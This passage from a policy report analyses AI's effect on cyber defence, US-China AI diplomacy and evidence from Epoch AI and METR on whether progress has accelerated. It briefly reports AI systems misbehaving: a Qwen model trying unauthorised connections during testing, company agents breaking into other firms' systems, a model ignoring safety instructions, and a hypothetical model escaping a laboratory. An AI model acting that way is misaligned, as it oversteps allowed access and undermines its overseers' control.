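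A later NCSC blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, refers in its summary to the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models. Both descriptions could be true even if progress is not accelerating. According to *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the NCSC's assessors draw on classified intelligence as well as industry knowledge and academic work, so readers cannot fully check their judgements. However, the NCSC gives dates and probabilities that events can prove wrong.

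### Warnings in Washington

American officials reacted to a single model before the Five Eyes agencies published their statement. In the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held emergency briefings for executives of major Wall Street banks about the cyber security risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to a second-hand report in Mint. If the report is right, two of the country's most senior economic officials thought one model's abilities were reason enough to act, whether or not that model was ahead of the trend.

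On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described what the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him about Mythos. Some experts thought the claim was overstated, and neither the NSA nor Anthropic answered requests for comment. Outsiders have only a politician's account of an agency's private assessment, which deserves less weight than a published test. On 22 June the head of the NSA's cyber security directorate signed the Five Eyes statement, which does not mention Mythos. Even if Warner's account were confirmed, it would describe one model's capability and would not show how fast AI is progressing.

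In November, the intelligence lead at the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, said that AI would make attacks so much faster and more numerous that defenders' "traditional cadence" would no longer work, according to Defense Daily's *ONCD Intelligence Lead Warns of AI Accelerating Cyber Attacks*. Defenders have traditionally watched for attacks in the wild, collected technical traces of them and turned those traces into detection rules. The official expects the faster and more numerous attacks to result from attackers adopting AI widely, which could happen even if the best models did not improve.

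On 18 November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on superintelligence. They said that AI was making it much easier to find and exploit weak software and that "our defences are not keeping pace". They asked for faster development and deployment of defensive AI tools and for strong security standards for autonomous agents. A month earlier they had urged Clayton to draw up a national strategy for AI safety and cyber defence.

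Some of the incidents the senators cited support that argument better than others. AI's discovery of flaws in PHP is directly relevant. They also mentioned data breaches at Japanese companies, a rogue AI that disrupted banking services, and a report by the Canadian company Cohere that a Chinese-developed Qwen model had tried to connect without authorisation to a server in China during testing. The Qwen case is about whether users can trust a model, which is a separate problem from how fast they can repair their software.

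The letter followed a week of technical failures, including a Microsoft outage, a halt to US air travel and a software problem at JPMorgan Chase. The day before it arrived, the top US homeland security official said the recent outages came from ageing computer systems in need of upgrades, not from cyberattacks. The outages are therefore not evidence of AI-enabled attacks, but they do support Horne's complaint about neglected technology, since systems that break down on their own are unlikely to be easy to defend.

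### Which steps depend on acceleration

The combined argument of these statements is that AI finds flaws faster, so organisations have less time to repair them before an attack, and defending at the usual pace no longer works. Many of the warnings also imply that defenders will keep falling behind even after they reform. The table separates the effects today's models could have from those that would require further progress.

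| Step | Is present capability enough? | What further progress would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds flaws faster | Yes | AI finds more flaws, including harder ones |
| The time to patch shrinks | Yes | Little, for organisations that already patch too late |
| The usual rhythm of defence fails | Yes, where repairs are slow | More organisations fall behind |
| Defenders stay behind after they reform | No | Steady progress would erode each reform; acceleration would erode it sooner |

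There is good evidence for the first step. Besides the PHP flaws, there are the results of Project DROMOS, an NCSC programme that uses frontier AI to search government code. Its pilot found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Someone still has to work out which of them an attacker could use, and attackers also need access to a capable model. Both obstacles could shrink even without better frontier models, as cheaper models spread and people build better tools around them.

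The second step involves a race. When a software maker releases a patch (a correction to a flawed program), attackers can compare the old version with the new one and see where the flaw was. They then try to write an attack before everyone has installed the patch. If organisations take P days to install it and attackers take E days to exploit the flaw, the organisations are exposed for

P − E days, whenever P is greater than E.

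An organisation that needs 30 days to install a patch is exposed for 10 days if attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the exposure rises to 25 days, but a further cut to one day raises it only to 29. Once attackers are clearly faster than the organisation, further gains in their speed add little exposure. In May 2025 the NCSC said that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. Before Mythos existed, many organisations were probably already slower to patch flaws than attackers were to exploit them.

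Installing updates quickly does not protect an organisation from a zero-day, a flaw that attackers find before the software's maker knows about it, because no patch exists yet. The Five Eyes agencies expect more zero-days as AI systems evolve. Better models could matter a lot here because they may find flaws that today's models miss.

The third step depends on the amount of work as well as its speed. Suppose AI finds 100 serious flaws a month in the software an organisation uses, and its staff can fix 60. The backlog grows by 40 a month and reaches 480 after a year, even though AI has not improved. This is presumably why techUK concludes from the NCSC's review that manual patching cannot keep up with the rate at which machines find flaws. The problem is worst for industrial equipment, which often goes a long time between updates.

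The rate of progress matters in the last step. Suppose the number of flaws AI finds doubles every d months, and an organisation that is just keeping up makes its repair work k times as productive. By the same arithmetic as for time horizons, it stays ahead for d × log₂ k months. An eightfold improvement lasts 12 months if discovery doubles every four months, and 6 months if it doubles every two. Steady exponential growth will therefore outrun any one-time reform, but defenders can plan around it because the same improvement always gives them the same amount of time. If the doubling time keeps getting shorter, the same improvement gives them less time with each repetition. Officials who say that their warning time is shrinking rely on the claim that the doubling time is getting shorter, for which they provide the least evidence.

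The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured rapid progress by AI agents on realistic attacks, but *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which it wrote with the NCSC, describes how defenders could use the same technology to strengthen systems and detect threats better. A software maker can use AI to search its code before release and remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. Because any one program has a limited number of flaws, AI could favour defence in the long run. The Five Eyes agencies seem to accept this, since they say AI will improve defence "over time".

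A security fix protects only those who install it. The NCSC judges that well-resourced organisations will gain the most from defensive AI, while those with old technology and little money will fall behind and become more attractive targets. Average security across the country could therefore improve while a hospital with obsolete equipment became less safe.

Patching also deals with only part of the problem. At large organisations, 88% of the incidents in the NCSC's review began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. Faster patching does little against a criminal who has a genuine password. AI can help such criminals too, even if it isn't at the frontier. In ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, Tom Lovell, head of security services at the IT company Infinity Group, said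 attackers could automate more of the process, from identifying exposed systems to writing convincing phishing messages.

Governments work to a much slower timetable than the Five Eyes statement's. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still at report stage in the House of Commons in May 2026, having been carried over from the previous session. Cyber Shield, a planned national system of automated defence, is a five-year programme with £60 million for its first phase. If AI capabilities doubled every four months, they would double 15 times before the programme ended. Nobody can design defences today against the particular attacks that the models of that time might make possible. This is a practical reason for the NCSC's long-term aim of building technology that rules out whole classes of flaw and limits the damage from those that remain.

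## Officials who want to win the race, and officials who want agreed limits

Cyber agencies have to defend the systems a country already runs, but political leaders can also try to shape how AI develops. When progress is fast, leaders who fear that a rival will get ahead want to speed up, while those who fear that nobody will be able to control the technology want common rules. In public, American officials mostly argue for speeding up and Chinese officials for common rules. By November 2026, though, the US Treasury secretary was making both arguments in a single interview.

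### The American case for going faster

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), an order on AI for the military and intelligence services. In it, he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He argued that bureaucracy under earlier administrations had stifled adoption while competitors kept building AI for war and espionage.

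Most of the memorandum is about how quickly the government adopts AI, rather than how quickly companies develop it. Trump gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. He wanted to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Officials also had 90 days to plan more computing power, including high-security facilities and a test range. These steps would not necessarily make the best models improve faster.

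Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and a review every year after that, because of AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities". Even at the slowest rate in METR's January figures, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 3.6 between reviews.

In the memorandum, Trump also told agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not lift its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to The News International's *US plans to accelerate development and use of AI for national security* (2026).

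In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses Trump of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. That seems a little harsh, since his memorandum requires agencies to test their systems, keep them controllable and hold commanders responsible for their use. But it gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce those duties in court.

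In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Mint reported. On 20 November, after returning from a meeting with China's leader Xi Jinping, he said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which Trump had ordered federal agencies on 29 September to use instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. When American officials now talk about superintelligence, they usually mean AI in general, not systems that surpass people at everything.

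On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific reason for staying ahead, saying that attacks using AI come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. His claim about where attacks come from is wrong if taken literally. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their own agents broke into other companies' systems. But the worry about Chinese models has some support. The security firm Irregular found that a model from the Chinese company Z.AI carried out complex cyberattacks in simulations and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignored safety instructions.

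Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, makes a similar case about rivals. He told The Wall Street Journal that the risk of not being first is great, according to To Thema Online's *Ο Τραμπ διόρισε τον Τζέι Κλέιτον «τσάρο» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στις ΗΠΑ*. Asianet Newsable reported that in October he named Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China as countries with significant AI skills and said, "We need to stay ahead of them."

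### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration wants companies to address safety concerns at home by policing themselves. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their own boards. They also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways".

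Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it appears to have no legal force. None of the reported commitments limits how fast the companies may develop AI, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called that same month for regulation and rigorous testing of powerful models. Trump said "negative forces" were behind such worries.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by Clayton, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out that nothing released at that stage gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord. At its first meeting, on 15 October, members set up a working group, led by Clayton and the national cyber director, to implement the accord. Trump has since replaced the cyber director.

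Clayton told CNBC the next day that the meeting had produced "a protocol and a path" for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The members created committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that they also commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers, which will cover cyber security and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of the models.

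The reporting committee could do the most to give officials time to prepare. Its leader, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, is tasked with developing ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Force will also consider whether the law should require such warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would help officials even if no one can tell how fast AI is improving.

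The Force has 120 days, so its deadline is about mid-February 2027 if the count starts at the first meeting. Based on METR's January figures, time horizons would grow to 1.5 to 2.5 times their starting length in that time. The members will therefore be advising on models somewhat weaker than those companies have by then, though most of their advice about reporting should still apply.

Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compares his approach to finance, where regulators worked with the industry to develop models of risk. But financial regulators can also fine a bank or broker that breaks the rules, and the accord gives nobody that power over AI companies. Clayton has said that the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission would deal with any wrongdoing, but they can act only under existing laws. Democratic representative Lori Trahan said the initiative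 lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and her fellow Democrat in the House, Josh Gottheimer, asked whether it would offer real protection or just good publicity.

### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

Xi argued for common rules at both of his autumn meetings with Trump. Chinese and American negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, at a White House summit on 24 September, Xi urged Trump to adopt safeguards, but Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

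The White House then announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. China's account, as summarised in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), is less specific about procedures and puts more weight on preventing misuse.

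The difference was wider after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's statement that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's general appeal for coordination and human control but no such agreement.

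| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| White House, September | A channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | The two sides can continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomy for AI in major military actions; "joint guardrails" | The two sides should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

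The Chinese wording could cover much more than the American wording. For example, it could cover a model that escapes from a laboratory and hacks a bank, which is out of human control but has not launched a military operation. But a general appeal for human control leaves open whether a person must approve each strike or only be able to call it off. China may well accept Bessent's version, but so far only the American side has publicly said that it does.

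Trump's position is also unclear. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" and said of super intelligence that "it may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or dates. The two statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal with one rival. He also told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

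Bessent is more consistent. In a speech earlier in November, he said the two countries were setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He sees no conflict between this and the race, since keeping a human in charge of a major attack has "nothing to do with competition".

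But he also thinks the talks depend on the United States being ahead. In May he said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then take them to the rest of the world.

China's position also suits its interests. A country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the leader, so Xi's appeals alone do not prove that he fears AI more than Trump does. His government also opposes the limits Washington sets unilaterally. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued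 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

Some American legislators want limits too, but they have had little success. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human responsibility and skill in military uses of AI, but Congress has passed neither. In September Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have required companies to install a kill switch for rogue AI systems, because he objected to regulating a whole industry this way. Meanwhile, on 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

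### The same pace, different conclusions

These disputes are not really about how fast AI is improving, and nobody on either side has argued that the other has misjudged the pace. Trump cites rapidly evolving capabilities as a reason to review weapons policy every year, and Bessent cites rapid development as a reason to talk to China. Xi gives no estimate of the pace in his published remarks on AI.

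Bessent came closest to describing the pattern of AI progress. In May he said Google and OpenAI would soon make "step function" gains like the one he saw in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Taken literally, that describes a series of one-time jumps rather than a lasting rise in the rate of progress. He also said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they patched their software.

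METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed came out two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting. No government appears to have responded to it publicly. Bessent, Trump and Xi all discussed AI in those two weeks, but press accounts of their remarks don't mention METR. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ETV Bharat, reported the finding alongside the administration's policy of encouraging AI companies to police themselves, but quoted no official reaction.

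METR's report could have strengthened either side's case. Officials who want to win the race can read it as proof that an American company is pulling ahead and that a rival could do so with the same methods, while those who want limits can read it as proof that the time left to agree on them is shrinking. To decide between these positions, officials would need evidence on whether a lead can be kept and whether compliance with an agreement can be verified.

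### What a lead is worth if a rival can copy it

Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot", but neither he nor Bessent has said by how many months. The faster AI progresses, the larger the capability gap that a lead of a given number of months represents. If the time horizon doubles every d months, a country with a lead of L months has models that can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as those its rival's models can handle. The table applies this formula to METR's three doubling times.

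| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month lead | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.4x | 1.9x |
| 131 days | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 89 days | 2.0x | 4.1x |

Acceleration makes a given lead more valuable, which is a real argument for protecting it. But a rival six months behind still gets the same capability six months later. The lead provides lasting security only if the leader uses those months well, for instance by finding and repairing flaws before the rival's models can exploit them. Organisations that are slow to install updates would hardly benefit from these repairs.

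Trump's claim that the winner wins everything holds only if a lead grows by itself. This could happen if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one country has a six-month lead and makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which is Lifland and colleagues' estimate of AI's present effect, while its rival stays at the old pace. After a year the leader would be more than 14 months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace. If both countries moved at the same speed, neither would have won, because the lead would still be six months.

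Theft could erase either lead in a day. A trained model is a set of files, so a spy who copies them gets all the capability that training produced. If the thief can then improve the model as fast as its makers can, the makers never regain their lead. If the thief can only run it, the makers regain a month of lead every month. Any ability the model has to speed up research makes the race seem worth winning because it widens the lead, but the thief would get that ability too, which makes the model more worth stealing.

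A rival can gain a lot without stealing the model itself. One method is distillation, which means asking a model a very large number of questions and training another model on its answers. Spies can also steal ideas. In January a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on charges of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Clayton cited the OpenAI case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States, though he did not claim that a foreign state was behind it.

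Trump responded to this danger in the June memorandum by telling the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department to help willing companies protect their models, including against distillation. The help could include threat intelligence, staff vetting and better security at data centres. But he also ordered agencies to make frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay" and to set up exchanges for sharing models across several secure networks. More people would have access to the models, and more places would need guarding. The memorandum does not set a level of protection that a company must reach before it builds a more powerful model.

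Chips are harder to copy than models. A government that stole a frontier model would still need many advanced processors to run it at scale or train its successor. This makes the November restrictions on remote access a sensible part of the race strategy, since Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power in foreign data centres. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. He also said China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it may buy under licence. But that could be because Beijing prefers domestic chips, even inferior ones, to dependence on Washington.

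Racing to build the best model is therefore a weak plan on its own. The United States' advantage in chips looks more likely to last, and it would let the country run more copies of a model that both countries had. Neither a better model nor more chips would stop an attacker from using a model that a company has published openly. Clayton acknowledged this when he warned that such models can serve "nefarious" purposes.

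### Limits without a way to detect breaches

The case for limits has a matching weakness. A government that cares only about its own advantage will keep to a limit if

G < p × C,

where G is what it would gain by breaking the limit, p is the chance that the other side finds out, and C is the cost of being caught. If being caught costs ten times what cheating gains, the chance of detection has to be above 10%. If that chance is close to zero, hardly any penalty is large enough.

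A faster pace makes an agreement to limit AI development harder to maintain. Six months of secret development multiply the time horizon by 1.9 at METR's slowest doubling time and by 4.1 at its fastest. The gain from cheating rises accordingly, so the agreement needs better inspection or heavier penalties. A government that would rather comply might also cheat out of fear, because it cannot tell whether its rival already has.

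The understanding on military AI that Bessent described has no public arrangement for inspection. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major. Outsiders would find compliance very hard to check because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner can switch between the two by changing the software.

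The understanding still has some value. Generals have their own reasons not to let software start a war, so a country may gain little by breaking this limit, or even lose by it. Trump's memorandum already requires the armed forces to preserve the chain of command. An agreement can reassure each side that the other has thought about the problem, and it gives officers a reason to object if someone proposes removing the human from the decision. It is most likely to fail in a fast-moving war, when waiting for a person's approval could mean losing.

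The incident channel depends even less on detection. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into the US company Hugging Face in July. Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation. The American government would benefit from sending that message even if it did not trust China at all. It would first need to know what had happened, so the early-warning system that Michael's committee is considering matters for incidents abroad as well as at home.

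A limit on the pace of AI development would be much harder to police. METR's investigators visited Anthropic at the company's invitation, saw internal data and interviewed staff, but METR still found that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Inspectors from a rival country would presumably see less and get less help. They might be able to count chips or watch large data centres being built, but they could not tell from that how much faster AI was making the research inside.

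Anthropic's reason for the redactions shows how the two strategies conflict. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing what drives its speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and argued that reviewers understand the situation better with more access. A government trying to protect a lead has the same reason for secrecy as Anthropic. But to agree with a rival on a limit to the pace of development, it would have to show that rival some of the evidence it is trying to protect from theft.

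## Did the rate of progress change, and when?

Officials on all sides assume that AI is progressing quickly, but researchers can test the narrower claim that the rate of progress has changed. The public evidence suggests that progress on maths and programming tests became roughly twice as fast during 2024. Publicly released models show no clear sign of another change since then.

### Predicting later models from earlier ones

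Epoch AI's study of 16 April 2026 is the most careful public test of whether progress sped up. Epoch's analysts used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a maths index and an index based on the coding test WeirdML V2. They built the maths index from models' answers to individual questions in several tests, including FrontierMath and mock versions of a US school competition. They adjusted the WeirdML results for lucky guesses and for tasks where a perfect score is impossible. If guessing scores 20% and the best achievable score is 90%, a raw score of 55%, halfway between the two, counts as 50%.

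Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. Besides the straight line, the quadratic, the hyperbola and the separate lines for reasoning models and other models, there were four more:

- a line that can bend once, at a date the software picks
- y = a + t(b + c ln t), which steepens slowly
- a power law, y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1
- an exponential, y = a + b × e^(ct)

Because the horizons were already logarithms, an exponential on that measure means double-exponential growth in hours.

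A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, even when its extra bends only reflect noise. The analysts therefore tested how well each curve predicted the scores of later models. They fitted it to the models released before a cutoff date, measured its error on those released afterward, then added the next model to the data and repeated the process. The earliest cutoffs were January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the maths index and January 2025 for WeirdML.

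Their measure of error was the root mean square:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted − actual)²)

Squaring makes large misses count for more. For example, misses of 1, 1 and 5 points give an RMSE of 3, although the average miss is 2.3. The analysts decided in advance to rank the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. They also checked predictions over shorter and longer periods.

Companies release models more often than they used to, which could make progress look faster than it is. To check for this, the analysts prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a new record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score day by day, and one of these drew straight lines between records so that frequent releases would have no effect. All four versions led to the same main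 conclusions.

Progress on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the maths index was clearly faster than a single straight line from 2023 would imply. Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted these three measures best. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

The frontier's rate of progress on the ECI nearly doubled. The factor of two to three compares two kinds of model rather than measuring that increase.

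### Why the study cannot pick one curve

Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the two separate lines. To test how secure the ranking was, the analysts removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily data, and checked whether a different curve then predicted best. They counted a curve among the best if it outperformed the one ranked first overall in at least 5% of these trials. They describe this as an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test, and conclude that they cannot determine a precise growth rate.

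Six months is too short to separate the candidates. Suppose the index is climbing at 15 points a year. On one curve the slope stays at 15, and on another it rises by 3 points a year every year. After t years the two differ by

½ × 3 × t² points.

The difference is less than half a point after six months, which no one could detect with today's tests. After three years it is 13.5 points, or almost a year of progress at the current rate. Existing data therefore can't rule out the curves with the most worrying implications.

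Unlike the other curves, the two-line curve also benefits from hindsight. By April 2026 the analysts already knew that reasoning models had done well, so they knew which models to put on a separate line. The split between reasoning models and the rest is also not clean, because companies made several changes within a few months. They began using more computing power to answer each question, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out intermediate steps. The study shows that progress sped up around the time of these changes, but it can't show which of them was responsible.

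The analysts found no speed-up on WeirdML, which suggests that the acceleration does not extend to every kind of task. A model taking this test gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there did not speed up because companies have not trained their models for such tight conditions. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the analysts could also have missed a real speed-up.

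All three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Companies have deliberately worked on both areas, and answers in both are easy to check. The analysts warn that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. An official worried about AI writing software exploits has more reason to rely on their result than one worried about AI giving military advice, because it is easy to test whether an exploit works.

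### The index before and after 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, puts the acceleration at April 2024, when growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the doubling time fell from seven and a half months to four.

The estimated date of the bend, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September. That counts slightly against the theory that reasoning models caused the change, but the estimate may be too early. If the two lines have to meet at the bend, a sudden jump in the data makes the estimated date earlier. The slopes differ by 7 points a year, so starting the steeper line five months early adds about 3 points by September. A 3-point jump when reasoning models arrived,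 followed by the steeper slope, would look much the same. This fits Epoch AI's later study, which combines a jump with a steeper line.

The table helps show whether the index has steepened again. It gives the scores Epoch AI has published for four OpenAI models that were at or near the frontier, and the average pace of change since the previous model.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year since the previous model |
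|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | about 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 11.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about 16 |

A line that starts at o1's score and rises by a constant 14 points a year reaches 166.7 when GPT-6 Astra comes out, almost exactly that model's actual score. The last column seems to show progress getting steadily faster, but the apparent speed-up after 2024 comes from GPT-5, which is less than two points below the line. That small gap makes the period before GPT-5 look slow and the period after it look fast. The scores also come from different editions of the index, which can change a model's score by a few tenths of a point.

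Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year on the index since late 2024. OpenAI, which runs an internal version of the index, puts the rise at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but the two estimates cover different periods and may come from different sets of models and tests, so the gap is weak evidence of further acceleration. It is also much smaller than the change in 2024, when the yearly rate rose by nearly 90%.

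A reported frontier score of 174 in November 2026 would be more unusual. By then, a line rising 14 points a year from o1 would have reached about 170, and one rising 16.4 points a year from GPT-5 about 171. The score would be three or four points higher, putting it two to four months ahead of those trends. It would also be 7 points above GPT-6 Astra's score from less than three months earlier, a pace of more than 30 points a year.

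That last figure is a poor basis for extrapolation, because one score above the trend doesn't show that the trend has changed. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and models make news when they score higher than expected, so the latest record often looks like the start of a steeper trend. The old trend would reach 174 in about March 2027. If the best score is well above 174 by then, a real change in slope becomes much more likely.

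These scores describe released models, but METR's finding that Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before also covers models the company has not released.

### METR's doubling times

METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. All three estimates include the rapid progress of 2025's models, so growth in the early years must have been slower than the 196-day average suggests.

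Comparing individual models avoids the overlap. Lee reports that GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of about 40 minutes in December 2024. That tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, or one every 190 days. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, three more doublings in just under a year, or one every 118 days. On these figures, progress became about 1.6 times as fast, a somewhat smaller speedup than METR's doubling times of 196 and 89 days suggest.

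That ratio may be too low, because the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes inflates the progress from GPT-4 to o1. The same stretch also makes progress look too fast in METR's 89-day figure, because the models of early 2024 had not yet passed it.

More reassuringly, when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimated speed of progress changed far more than the estimated acceleration. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and the doubling time since 2023 fell by a similar proportion, from 165 days to 131. The recent rate was 1.51 times the longer-run rate before the revision and 1.47 times afterwards.

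METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 earlier model scores. The other 19 models were no longer available, needed new software to run, or were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. The smaller sample is another reason to trust the general pattern more than the exact number of days.

### Uncertain human times

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR used a very small and biased sample of people to measure how long tasks take humans, and that the tasks are contrived. METR itself has pointed out that none of the tasks involves working with or competing against other agents, and that few penalise mistakes heavily. Witkin thinks these faults are so serious that one can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

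That is a much stronger objection to the length of a horizon than to a change in its growth. If METR's testers were twice as slow as typical professionals on every task, all horizons would be twice as long as they should be and the doubling time would stay the same. A bias that grows smoothly with task length does more damage. Suppose the recorded time is

recorded time = c × (true time)^(1+g),

where g is above zero. The logarithm of every horizon then grows 1 + g times too fast. The true doubling time would be longer than METR's, but by the same proportion in 2020 as in 2025. An error of this kind could not make a steady trend look like an accelerating one.

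To do that, the error would have to start or get worse at a particular task length. This is a concern because METR has mostly had to guess how long humans take on its longer tasks. If those guesses are twice the true times, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could be as short as 160 minutes. The horizon would then have doubled only twice between o1 and Opus 4.5, once every 177 days, and nearly all of the speed-up from a doubling time of 190 days would disappear.

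An error that large seems unlikely. If METR had badly overestimated how long the long tasks take people, those tasks should have been easier for models than their recorded length suggests. Nguyen and Fithian's comparison of difficulty with human time shows no such pattern outside the easy stretch. The check is weakest for the longest tasks, which few models have been able to do.

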